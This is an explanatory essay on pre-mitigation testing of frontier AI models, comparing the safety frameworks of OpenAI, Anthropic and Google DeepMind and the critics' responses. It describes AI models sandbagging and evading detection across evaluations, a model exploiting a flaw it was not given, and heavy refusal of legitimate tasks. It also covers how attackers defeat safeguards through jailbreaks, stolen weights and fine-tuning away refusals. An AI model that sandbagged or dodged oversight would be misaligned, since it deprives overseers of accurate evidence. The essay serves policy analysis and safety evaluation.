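# Why AI companies test models with their safeguards removed, and what critics make of it

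## What a pre-mitigation model is

A pre-mitigation model is a version of an AI model that its developer tests without the safeguards the model will have on release. A safeguard, or mitigation, is anything a company adds to reduce harm, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering requests and answers, monitoring use, or limiting who gets access. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test versions with absent or reduced safeguards for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended computer network. They evaluate the protected product separately.

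Outside critics dispute what these tests prove. A high score without safeguards does not measure harm, and testers may get a low score with safeguards only because they gave up early. Much of the argument is about which version of the model a company tested and what it wanted to find out.

### The versions of one model

The base model is the product of the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The developer has not yet trained it to refuse requests or follow instructions reliably, so testers have to prompt it carefully. Its only safeguard, if it has one, is that the developer filtered hazardous material out of its training data. Company staff can use the base model, and so can anyone who obtains its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), either by stealing them or because the developer published them.

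A helpful-only model has had further training to follow instructions but none to refuse harmful ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses the term for a version without any safeguards. The helpful-only version in Anthropic's biology tests still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks. It also came from an earlier point in training than the released model, and Anthropic thought that some of its errors of scientific judgement might be worse than the final model's. Anthropic's staff and the outside experts it engages can use such a version, but members of the public could do so only if it were stolen.

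Testers can go further and train a model for one particular misuse. In the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) planned to test "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector" alongside base models. Such a model has no safeguards and may be more capable in the chosen field than any model the company sells. To build one, an outsider would need either the weights, some expertise and computing power, or a company willing to sell fine-tuning without checking what the customer does with it.

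The refusal-trained model has learned to decline harmful requests but runs without filters. Mythos 5.1 is close to this. It has the same weights as Fable 5.1, the version on general sale, but Anthropic relaxes some of Fable's extra safeguards against risky biology and cybersecurity work for vetted people and organisations. In one passage of its card, Anthropic describes Mythos as having "no safeguards". This wording is loose, since Anthropic reports elsewhere in the card that Mythos refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, Google similarly offers a variant of Gemini 3.8 Flash with looser cyber restrictions to vetted defenders only.

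The last version is the deployed system, the model as people use it. Anthropic (2026) still has on its policy page an October 2024 plan for four layers around the model: access controls, classifiers that check requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring afterwards, and a procedure for finding and patching jailbreaks (prompts that get round the safeguards). Anyone with an account can use this version, but they may not always get the model they expect. When a biology question triggers Fable 5's safeguards, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update in August that reduced these switches by about 85% in the company's testing. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how switching models affected an outside test of long tasks. The evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, and Claude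 Opus 4.8 took over partway through some of them. They compared Fable 5 with other models both on "untouched" tasks, where it alone had produced the answers, and on composite tasks, where Opus 4.8 had supplied some or all of the response.

"Pre-mitigation" can refer to the base model, the helpful-only model or the model trained for misuse. "Post-mitigation", the other column in OpenAI's 2023 scorecard, is vaguer, because it can refer to either a model that has only been trained to refuse or the whole deployed system. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) defines the version to be tested by its behaviour, calling for "a negligible rate of safety-based refusals" on the dangerous-capability tests, whether or not that requires a separate model.

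### Ability, protection and harm

People often confuse three questions about a model: what it can do, whether its safeguards hold, and how much harm its use will cause. A test can answer one without answering the others.

For example, Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign. The fully trained model refused, which was evidence about its safeguards but not its ability, because a model can refuse a task whether or not it could do it well. Only the helpful-only version's result was evidence about ability, since that version attempted the task and fell well short of what an autonomous campaign would need.

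Harm depends on facts outside the model, such as how many people want to cause it, what else they would need, and what they could already do with a textbook or a rival product. The risk a model adds to what already exists is its marginal risk. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on LessWrong, says that apart from the classifiers, the public is protected mainly because hardly anyone is driven to create or use deadly pathogens, a claim that no score on a biology test could confirm or refute.

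Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) comes closest to separating the questions. Google's staff first assess "inherent risk", which in practice means measuring the model's abilities against set levels. They then assess residual risk, the risk that remains with safeguards in place, and decide whether to accept it. But this second step still combines how well the safeguards held up in testing with the size of the release, the record of past misuse and the strength of rival models.

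### Threat models, thresholds and the three frameworks

A company decides which abilities matter by starting from a threat model, a stated account of who could use a model to cause which harm and how. From this it derives a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which its framework calls for stronger protection. A typical example is OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, in version 2 of its framework (April 2025). A model reaches this threshold if it gives novices with a basic technical background meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat.

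Companies use different baselines for that comparison. Google measures added harm against a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of 8 July, suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The same model could therefore add more harm against one company's baseline than against another's.

Testers also have to get the model to do its best, through good prompts, tools or further training. This is called elicitation. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the policies of seven companies, including these three, provide for it.

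The companies set out their thresholds, and what follows from crossing one, in three documents.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework appeared in beta on 18 December 2023, and version 2 followed on 15 April 2025. Under version 2, a model that reaches the High capability level needs adequate safeguards before release and tighter security. One that reaches the Critical level also needs safeguards during development. In May 2026 OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, was the company's first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives two ways to qualify, one of which is finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company responded by isolating the model more strictly, encrypting its saved copies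 and monitoring everything it did internally, among other measures. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complains that version 2 sets no standard for how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards are enough.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dates from 19 September 2023. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), dated 14 May 2025, still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, changed what a threshold triggers, so that each one now leads to two lists of protections. Anthropic plans to apply the first list whatever its competitors do. It recommends the second, more ambitious list to the whole industry but will not promise to adopt it alone.

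**Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework** began with version 1.0 on 17 May 2024. Its thresholds are "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explained, when version 3.0 came out on 22 September 2025, that a model that reaches a relevant level needs a safety case before external launch. A safety case is a detailed argument that the company has reduced the risk to a manageable level. Version 3.1 keeps that rule and adds a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe.

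### An invented example

Suppose a company writes 100 questions about hazardous biology (all figures here are made up). Its model answers 80 correctly with safeguards off and 4 with safeguards on. If a persistent user rephrases whatever the model refuses, the 4 rises to 30.

The score of 80 is a minimum estimate of the model's ability. Better prompts or tools might raise it, which is why OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound. The score doesn't show that a novice could make a weapon, because the test involves answering questions, not laboratory work. It also doesn't measure marginal risk, which depends on how well people do without the model. The model adds little on this test if a student with a search engine scores 75, but a lot if the student scores 10.

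The score of 4 shows that the safeguards stop nearly all plain requests. It doesn't measure the model's ability, and the model knows much more hazardous biology than such a low score would suggest. It also doesn't measure what happens when a user tries a second time.

The 30 is relevant to that user, but it means little without knowing how many attempts produced it. If each of the 80 questions the model can answer has a 1 in 20 chance of getting past the safeguards on any one try, then one try at each yields 4 answers on average. If the tries are independent, nine yield 80 × (1 − 0.95⁹), or about 30, and twenty yield about 51. Real attempts are not independent, because users learn what works and companies ban accounts. Still, a result of 30 could reflect strong safeguards after prolonged attempts or weak ones after a few minutes. It also doesn't show whether those 30 answers include the steps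 where amateurs fail, or how many people would try.

### Published weights and silent filters

The definitions fit less well when a company publishes a model's weights. People who download the model can run it without the filters and monitoring on the company's servers, and they can train the refusals away. Google gives this as a reason for guarding weights, since their release may allow the removal of any safeguard "trained into or deployed with the model". In the invented example, the 4 and the 30 no longer matter much, because a capable user can get to 80, and may get beyond it by training the model for the misuse they have in mind. Because the public can make a version trained for misuse, OpenAI, in version 2 of its framework (April 2025), includes fine-tuning in the test where a company will release the weights. "Pre-mitigation" here describes how the developer ran the test, not a protection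 that users will face. Whether publishing the weights leads to harm still depends on who wants to misuse the model and what they could do without it.

A test with filters that record but do not block is harder to classify. If the underlying model is helpful-only, every answer reaches the tester, so the filters don't affect the measurement of ability and the test is pre-mitigation. If the model has learned to refuse, its score will understate its ability with or without the filters. The recordings also show how many answers the filter would have stopped. If it flags 70 of 80 answers, for example, 10 would have got through at the first attempt had it been blocking. The recordings cannot show how users would have changed tactics after being blocked.

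In a released product, though, the same silent filter can be a safeguard if someone acts on what it records. OpenAI counts usage monitoring as a protection separate from refusals, on the reasoning that even if the model gives harmful help, the company can catch the user before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale. That is plausible for a project that takes months of questions, but much less so when the user needs only one answer. Describing a test only as "safeguards off" therefore leaves out too much. Testers have to say which safeguards were off and whether anyone was monitoring the rest.

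## The companies' reasons for testing without safeguards

The companies test models without safeguards because a model that refuses a dangerous task may still be able to do it. Determined people can get round its refusals, or train them out of a stolen copy. Protection against such people takes time to build, so a company has to learn of a dangerous ability early. By this reasoning, a company should decide how much protection a model needs based on what an attacker could get it to do, and the model's behaviour with ordinary customers is a poor guide to that. The steps of this argument are spread across the three frameworks, and the companies have not all turned it into the same rule.

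### Refusals hide ability

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (19 September 2023), under the heading "False negatives due to harmlessness", Anthropic warned that a tester who asks a commercial model dangerous questions may get refusals and wrongly conclude that the model doesn't know the answers. In version 2.1 (31 March 2025), Anthropic instructed its testers to use models without harmlessness training or any other safety mechanism that could obscure an ability. At a minimum, the testers had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible.

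One objection is that a helpful-only version may differ from the released model in more than its refusals. The one Anthropic used for Fable 5.1's biology tests came from earlier in training, so a low score could reflect unfinished training. In version 1.0, Anthropic had already noted that a model tested partway through training may lack abilities that later stages would add, and it promised to do some fine-tuning before such tests.

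Anthropic tests several versions of a model and compares their scores. For Claude Opus 4.6, in early 2026, it used helpful-only versions, safety-trained versions and release candidates. If the helpful-only version does best, refusals probably lowered the other versions' scores. If a release candidate does best, the helpful-only version probably lacks some improvement from late in training, and the release candidate's score is the better guide to what the model can do. The comparison fails when a late stage of training adds a dangerous ability and the release candidate refuses to use it, because then every score is too low.

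### Attackers can get past safeguards

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023), Anthropic placed a model in its third safety level, ASL-3, if the model was dangerous as it stood or could become so with further work costing less than 1% of its original training. Anthropic wrote that refusal training "can almost certainly be fine-tuned away" within that budget, and concluded that it was probably irrelevant to whether a model belonged in ASL-3. The classification depended instead on the model's underlying knowledge and abilities. Anthropic would take refusals into account later, when deciding how to release the model.

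Version 2.1 (March 2025) told testers to assume that jailbreaks and theft of the weights were both possible. Google also raised concerns about theft of the weights in version 3.0 of its framework (22 September 2025). In version 3.1 (17 April 2026), it added unauthorised modification of the weights as another way to lose the safeguards.

However, stealing a model gives an attacker more than jailbreaking it does. A thief has the whole model, with no filters or monitoring. A jailbreaker is still using the company's servers, may get only some of the answers, and can lose the account. A test with every safeguard off therefore represents a thief's access fairly but overstates what most jailbreakers would get.

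When Anthropic narrowed its security standard in version 2.2 (14 May 2025), it explained that the weapons danger it had in mind involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model. According to its changelog, this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, one that works on almost any question, than through theft. A universal jailbreak brings the user close to the conditions of the test, so the possibility of one is still a reason to test without safeguards. But for biological weapons, theft is then a weaker reason than the earlier versions suggest.

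### Protection takes time to build

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) states this premise most plainly: many of the measures a highly dangerous model would need, such as tighter security, "require adequate lead time to implement". OpenAI therefore planned to test before, during and after training, including whenever "effective compute" more than doubled. Effective compute accounts for both the computing power used to train a model and improvements in training methods.

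In version 1.0 (September 2023), Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and it designed the tests to give a warning at one-sixth of the level of effective compute that worried it (C). In the worst case, a model is just below C/6 at one test, and the next test comes at 4 × C/6, or about 0.67C. Effective compute can then grow by another factor of 1.5 before it reaches C, which leaves some room for training to continue while the tests run.

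The weakness is that nobody knows where C is. Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in version 2.0 (15 October 2024), explaining in its changelog that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. It also extended the interval for retesting after improvements in fine-tuning and tools, from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed its teams to put frequent testing ahead of good testing. Google still has a buffer but has not published its size. In version 3.1 (April 2026), it uses "alert thresholds", which are meant to trigger when a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

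The argument for testing early is also an argument for testing without safeguards, because a model in the middle of training mostly has none yet. A company that waited for the protected version would learn how dangerous the model was only after building the safeguards, when it needed that information to decide how strong to make them.

It is less certain how much warning the tests give in practice. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of evaluations. GPT-6 Astra came out 27 days later. In version 2 of its framework (15 April 2025), OpenAI had promised to start work on safeguards as soon as a model looked likely to cross a threshold, so some of this work may well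 have begun before the announcement. Even so, four weeks is little time for any safeguard work not already under way.

### What an attacker could extract

If these premises hold, a company should base its model's security on the test results without safeguards. In its 2023 beta, OpenAI used the pre-mitigation score to set the level of security and the post-mitigation score to decide whether it could release the model. A model that scored "high" before mitigations needed hardened security even if refusals lowered its post-mitigation score to "low", since a thief might be able to remove the refusals.

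Google applies this reasoning less strictly, treating a dangerous result without safeguards as a reason for strong protection that other considerations can outweigh. In version 3.1 (April 2026), Google recommends a security level for each critical capability level, but also considers who would gain from the ability. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it recommends less than the highest security, partly because the modestly funded groups that would gain most are unlikely to be skilled at stealing weights. Google may also accept weaker security if it matches what rivals apply to similar models.

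OpenAI has changed which attacker its tests assume. In 2023 it wanted the "worst known case" in each field, so it planned to test both base models with tailored prompts and models trained for a particular misuse. In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework (April 2025), OpenAI aims to estimate what the adversary in its threat model could extract from the model it intends to release. Testers use the strongest settings, the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks) and a version that almost never refuses. They should match their effort to the access an attacker would have, for example by fine-tuning a model whose weights OpenAI will release.

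OpenAI no longer asks its testers to build the most dangerous version they can of a model whose weights stay private, though the wording still allows fine-tuning in these tests. This makes sense for customers, who cannot retrain the model, but someone who stole the weights could. OpenAI relies on security to prevent theft, yet under version 2 the High security standard applies only once a model has reached High, and the test for High may leave out capabilities a thief could add by retraining. A thief could therefore take a model that tested just below the threshold and push it above within a few weeks.

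Anthropic was more cautious on this point in version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (March 2025). It assumed that a realistic attacker could fine-tune a model, and it included a safety margin in case someone stole the model and improved it in the months after testing. However, it considered only techniques within reach of a moderately resourced group.

OpenAI also narrowed the requirements for when it must test. In 2023 it planned to test continually, but version 2 requires tests before deployment and adds a checkpoint during development only if forecasts point to a possible severe risk. Publishing the weights of an existing model, or letting customers fine-tune it, can require a new assessment. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI gives no details of the capability tests, so an outsider cannot tell from the framework how hard the testers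 have to try.

The fuller test is still used for open-weight models. Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared them with other open and closed models. These versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its High capability level in both fields. At most, they slightly increased the biology capability available from open-weight models. OpenAI used these results in deciding to publish the models.

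This is much better evidence about an open model than a test of the released version, because it includes the retraining that a hostile user would try. But it shows only the worst that OpenAI itself managed to produce. The comparison with o3 also depends on OpenAI having judged o3 correctly. If its testers had missed some of o3's abilities, the retrained model's weaker performance would be less reassuring.

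### What the newest frameworks require

Anthropic dropped its instruction to test models without harmlessness training when it rewrote its policy in 2026. In version 3.4 (8 July 2026), it no longer tells testers which version of a model to use. It still discusses jailbreaks and stolen weights, but as dangers that a developer's argument for safety should address. Anthropic's explanation is that AI is developing too fast for it to specify in advance which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. The company instead promises a Risk Report every three to six months, with its evidence about each model's abilities.

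Anthropic still tests helpful-only models, as its system cards for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 show. But it could now stop without amending its policy, and outsiders would learn of the change only from a later report or system card.

Google's framework has a different gap, since the passages on testing in versions 3.0 (September 2025) and 3.1 (April 2026) include no instruction to remove refusal training or switch off filters. Google asks for suitable scaffolding and other enhancements, and in version 3.1 it added extra computing power at the time of use. Version 2.0 (Google DeepMind, 2025), dated 4 February 2025, required tests of how close a model was to a critical capability level. Google defines those levels for a model without mitigations, which suggests testing without safeguards.

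Google's published rules would allow its testers to use a model that refuses requests, and those refusals could keep the score below the alert threshold. The testers may well use models that don't refuse, but it is surprising that Google doesn't specify this, since the whole process depends on the alert.

### The inability argument

Testing without safeguards can also spare a company from having to prove that its safeguards work. If a model cannot do something dangerous even with them off, an attacker gains nothing by getting past them. In version 2 (April 2025), OpenAI wrote that until then its models' own limitations had given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. In version 3.1 (April 2026), Google accepts the risk from a model that has reached none of the company's levels because such a model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to serious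 harm.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, notes that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has. This is because most tests are stand-ins for the real task, and are often easier. A model that can't answer questions about a laboratory procedure is unlikely to guide a novice through it, but one that answers them all might still fail to do so.

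Tests that a model fails therefore have to cover the relevant threats. In version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (March 2025), Anthropic asked its staff to show that they had identified the most likely and most consequential threats, that the tests gave strong evidence the model lacked the necessary skills, and that researchers with an attacker's resources could not get useful results from it. Staff also had to forecast how far further training and better elicitation might raise the scores. If Anthropic could not make this case, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold. OpenAI says it has treated some models this way "out of an abundance of caution".

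This puts the burden of proof in the right place, since doubt leads to more protection. It also means that the inability argument can fail before anyone shows that a model is dangerous. Anthropic expected that there might be a long period when it could neither show that a model was close to a threshold nor rule it out. OpenAI reported this kind of uncertainty about Astra in August 2026, when it said it could not rule out the Critical level.

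Even a company that relies on safeguards bases their required strength on a claim about what the model cannot do. Under version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy, a model that needed ASL-3 protection also had to be assessed further to confirm that it did not need ASL-4. The ASL-3 security standard did not cover state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic, on the ground that further testing should confirm that the model would add little to their ability to do harm.

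### When a low score misleads

OpenAI's view is that one round of elicitation gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023), Anthropic conceded that nobody could yet put a true upper limit on a generative model's capabilities. Taken strictly, this means that a low score can't prove a model is unable to do something.

The companies can answer that they need only good reason to think that realistic attackers will not do much better before the next test, not proof. The safety margins and repeated testing are meant to provide that reason. Anthropic also planned to stop offering a model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks if it found that it had underestimated the model after putting it on sale. No such remedy exists for published weights, which is one more reason to test open models more rigorously.

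Google concedes in version 3.1 that outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than its own assessors do, so it says its evaluations must be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, because it does not expect anyone to try much harder than its own engineers to speed up that work. Google can therefore also use its own rate of progress as evidence. This reasoning is persuasive, but it does not apply to biology or cyberattacks, where Google's staff are not trying to do what an attacker would.

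Sandbagging, when a model deliberately underperforms on a test, is harder to deal with than refusal because testers can mistake a deliberately wrong answer for ignorance. Removing the refusal training may not remove sandbagging either. Anthropic warned in version 1.0 that a more advanced model might conceal its abilities under some kinds of testing.

In version 2 (April 2025), OpenAI proposes that testers respond to sandbagging either by finding an elicitation method that overcomes it or by taking a conservative upper bound from the results that the model did not distort. The second option works only if testers can tell which results those are. In its May 2026 framework, OpenAI describes a middle tier of loss-of-control risk in which a model can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. A low score from such a model would be weak evidence of inability, even if it refused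 few or no requests. Training the model directly on the dangerous task might help, because it rewards good performance, but OpenAI no longer requires that kind of test when it keeps the weights private.

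## How the companies judge the protected product

A company can learn how much protection a model needs by testing it without safeguards. It has to judge separately whether the finished product has enough, and OpenAI has changed how it does this. In 2023, OpenAI planned to repeat the tests with the safeguards on and see whether the scores fell. Since April 2025, it has tried to assess the safeguards themselves, which brings its approach closer to those of Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

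### One model, two scores

Under the beta version of its Preparedness Framework (December 2023), OpenAI rated a model twice in each risk category, before and after mitigations, on a scale of low, medium, high and critical. It could release a model only if the post-mitigation score was medium or below, and could keep developing it only if that score was high or below.

OpenAI (2025) applied this method to o3-mini, a small reasoning model that it released on 31 January 2025. The pre-mitigation version was a research model that OpenAI had trained to help even when the answer would be unsafe. The post-mitigation version had the safety training of the public model. OpenAI also monitored use and ran moderation filters, but it did not include these in its definition of the post-mitigation model, so the post-mitigation score mostly measured refusals.

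In one test, the model had to order synthetic DNA from a supplier through a web browser. The pre-mitigation version succeeded 92% of the time and the post-mitigation version never did. (OpenAI describes these as success rates over ten attempts, which cannot give exactly 92%, so the figures are best treated as approximate.) The post-mitigation version could still use the browser, since both versions found the genome of an Ebola strain online 92% of the time. The most likely explanation for the zero is that the model declined to place the order, though OpenAI does not give the reason.

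Another test gave the opposite result. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, o3-mini scored 18% before mitigations and 23% after, a difference of about five questions. Safety training is unlikely to have taught the model biology. The gap may be due to chance or to other differences in how OpenAI trained the two versions. Either way, subtracting one score from the other does not isolate the effect of the safeguards.

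The second score made no difference to o3-mini's release. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders that reviews the results, gave both versions the same ratings, low for cybersecurity and medium for everything else, "to err on the side of caution." The model's ratings without safeguards were already low enough for release. OpenAI says that until April 2025 its models' limitations were enough to make them safe to deploy, so it seems to have abandoned the method before any release depended on it.

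### Why the second score misleads

In the change log to version 2 of the framework (15 April 2025), OpenAI called re-running capability tests on the safeguarded model a "flawed approach". It did not explain the flaw, but the o3-mini tests illustrate it well. Ten radiological and nuclear experts held 123 conversations with the pre-mitigation model and initially rated eight of them high risk, though reviewers later lowered all eight ratings. OpenAI then gave the prompts from those eight conversations to the post-mitigation model. Every response was rated low risk, and most were refusals.

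An expert who wanted the information would have reworded the question after the first refusal, but replaying a fixed prompt leaves that step out.

Much more recent figures illustrate how large the gap can be. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes two sets of results for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on severe biology requests without its production filters. On a mixture of synthetic prompts, real prompts and prompts from red-teaming (attempts to make a model misbehave), Sol responded safely 94.3% of the time. On prompts that attacker models wrote specifically to break earlier GPT models, it refused only 10.3% of the time. A company that saw only the first figure would think its refusal training was nearly complete.

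Re-running the tests can also underrate a company's safeguards, because the results don't reflect bans, identity checks or investigators who might notice a month of suspicious questions. A company could also easily improve its score by training the model to refuse questions that look like the test, which wouldn't make the product much safer.

In his commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman called the old method "totally inadequate" for the same basic reason. He argued that safeguards mostly work when someone simply asks the question, but users can get around them with a jailbreak.

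### Two reports instead of two scores

Version 2 separates the model's ability from the product's protection. Staff put the capability results in a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to interpret them. The Safety Advisory Group uses the report to decide whether the model has reached a threshold. Before deciding, it can ask for deeper work, such as a laboratory study.

If the model has reached a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report. In it, staff list the ways this release could lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They match each way with safeguards, give evidence of how well those work, assess the remaining risk and note any limitations. Each safeguard is supposed to have its own measure of success and pass mark.

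For misuse by customers, OpenAI must be able to make at least one of three claims about every plausible route to severe harm that it knows of:

- **Robustness:** users cannot get the dangerous ability out of the model, because it refuses and withstands jailbreaks. The evidence could include how often red-teamers succeed with a given amount of resources.
- **Usage monitoring:** OpenAI can catch or stop users before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale. It could test how many harmful requests its monitors miss, how fast staff respond, and how many accounts a red team can open undetected.
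- **Trusted access:** the people who get access will not use it to cause severe harm. Identity checks and a gradual release could support this.

This is a clear improvement on the second score. Monitoring can now count in a product's favor for catching people, and a refusal counts for little unless it survives an attack. But only one of the claims has to hold, so a product with weak refusals can still pass if OpenAI is confident enough in its monitoring or its customers.

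The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It considers the model's ability, the threat, the safeguards and the risk that other companies' models already pose. If a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and it must acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can act without the group, but the board can reverse that decision.

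### Verdicts on the new approach

Stein-Perlman thought the new structure was more sensible and showed clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together. His main complaint was that it set no standard of confidence. He pointed out that any dangerous model needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk, so the requirement barely defines what would be enough.

He accepted that robustness and the other claims were valid ways to argue that a product is safe from misuse. He had reservations only about using the prevalence of jailbreaks in past releases as evidence, because the rate among ordinary customers matters little if a single skilled team could do unacceptable damage. He also noted that OpenAI had promised independent audits of its scorecards in 2023 and then ignored the promise. Version 2 provides for outside testing only where OpenAI thinks a release warrants it, which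 he called weaker but more honest.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, was harsher. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he wrote that the new version felt "on net like a step backwards", partly because OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion as a risk. He saw little practical change in the rule for releasing dangerous models, since both versions allowed release once safeguards had reduced the risk, but he doubted that the safeguards would hold. He thought layered defences and identity checks would make misuse a lot harder, but that nobody knows how to make them robust, and he expected them mostly to gain time.

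Mowshowitz also objected to checking a list of plausible routes to harm, because a capable enough opponent may find one that isn't on the list. He noted that under the new method OpenAI can no longer call a model safe in general, only safe under stated conditions of access, tools and safeguards. If those change, it has to assess the model again.

The two critics disagree about whether the problem is fixable. Stein-Perlman's complaint would largely go away if OpenAI published a demanding standard and met it, but Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could meet such a standard for a model well above the threshold.

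OpenAI's account of its safeguards for Astra partly answers Mowshowitz. OpenAI concedes that universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, and says it aims to make finding one take considerable time and effort. For biology, it assumes that a novice would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so it worries less about a single bad answer than about persistent access. On that assumption, delaying an attacker is very useful, because each extra step gives OpenAI another chance to notice. The argument is much weaker for an attacker who needs only one working exploit, and it leaves open Stein-Perlman's question of how much time is enough.

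### How Anthropic and Google decide

OpenAI acknowledged in version 2 that its two reports parallel Anthropic's policy. Under versions 2.1 and 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy (March and May 2025), Anthropic had to show that the safeguards on an ASL-3 model were robust to persistent attempts to misuse it. Whether safeguards meet that standard is still a matter of judgement, but the standard is more specific than "sufficiently minimize" because it requires Anthropic to consider someone who keeps trying.

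In version 3 (February 2026 onwards), Anthropic relies more on its regular Risk Reports, which have to explain why the risk is acceptable given its models' abilities, the threats and its protections. Unlike a test before launch, these reports can take account of what has happened since release. The drawback is that outsiders who find the argument unconvincing will find it harder to show that Anthropic has broken a rule.

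Google DeepMind's equivalent is the safety case, in which it has to reach a conclusion about the risk, so a good result on one safeguard isn't enough. Version 3.1 of its framework (April 2026) also lets Google weigh the strength of rival models, among other things, so safeguards that were acceptable one year could become unacceptable the next.

All three companies now write their own arguments about the protected product's risk and judge those arguments themselves. None has published a figure for the risk it will accept, so Stein-Perlman's remark that the other companies' frameworks are "quite inadequate too" is fair at least on this point.

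### GPT-6 Astra

Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity makes it a hard test of the new approach. The published results come from several versions of the model, and a reader who doesn't know which version produced a result can easily misread it.

| Test | Version tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Astra with special access for vetted defenders | 100% |
| Cyber jailbreak prompts | Astra without production filters | 91.5% refused |
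| Writing proof-of-concept exploits | Astra by default | 2.4% completed |
| Writing proof-of-concept exploits | Astra with special access | 92% completed |
| Hands-on biology questions | Astra with its refusals | 63.3%, or 90% counting refusals as correct |
| Harmful biology requests | Safeguarded configuration | 82.9% refused |

ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine used in Chrome, and asks it to turn them into working attacks. When OpenAI announced Astra's perfect score on 1 September 2026, it noted that the results reflected Daybreak Blue access, which gives vetted defenders fewer refusals, and not the default configuration. The score is therefore evidence of what the model can do, and of what a dishonest or hacked defender might do with it, but it doesn't measure what someone with an ordinary account could get.

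The score may also overstate Astra's ability. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and broke in using a different one recalled from its training data. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff, and Astra succeeded 31.5% of the time. The two scores are not directly comparable, because ExploitBench combines five attempts and gives credit for partial progress. However, Astra found and exploited two previously unknown flaws during the second test.

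The strongest evidence for the Critical rating comes from trials on real software, in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas. Astra built a working attack on a browser in 29 hours. That build of the browser lacked some protections, and Astra needed 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also took control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI describes the tools and computing effort it allowed, but not how much it had reduced the model's refusals.

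The security company Irregular, an outside tester, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. The Critical threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", so OpenAI could have argued for a lower rating, but it chose the more cautious one. That rating describes the model's ability and does not establish how dangerous the public product is.

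The 91.5% refusal rate is a closer measure of the released product, but it covers only the model's own refusals. OpenAI tested the model on a fixed set of adversarial prompts without the classifiers that protect the released version, so the full product should stop more of these prompts. But real attackers can adapt their prompts, so they may succeed more often than the fixed set did.

The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, which refused 59%, is less impressive than it looks, because the attacker models had written the prompts to break earlier GPT models, including Sol's generation. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that it had not used to produce training data, which makes it less likely that Astra had merely learned to recognise them. The result is good evidence that Astra resists old attacks better than Sol does, but weaker evidence of how it would handle attacks designed for it.

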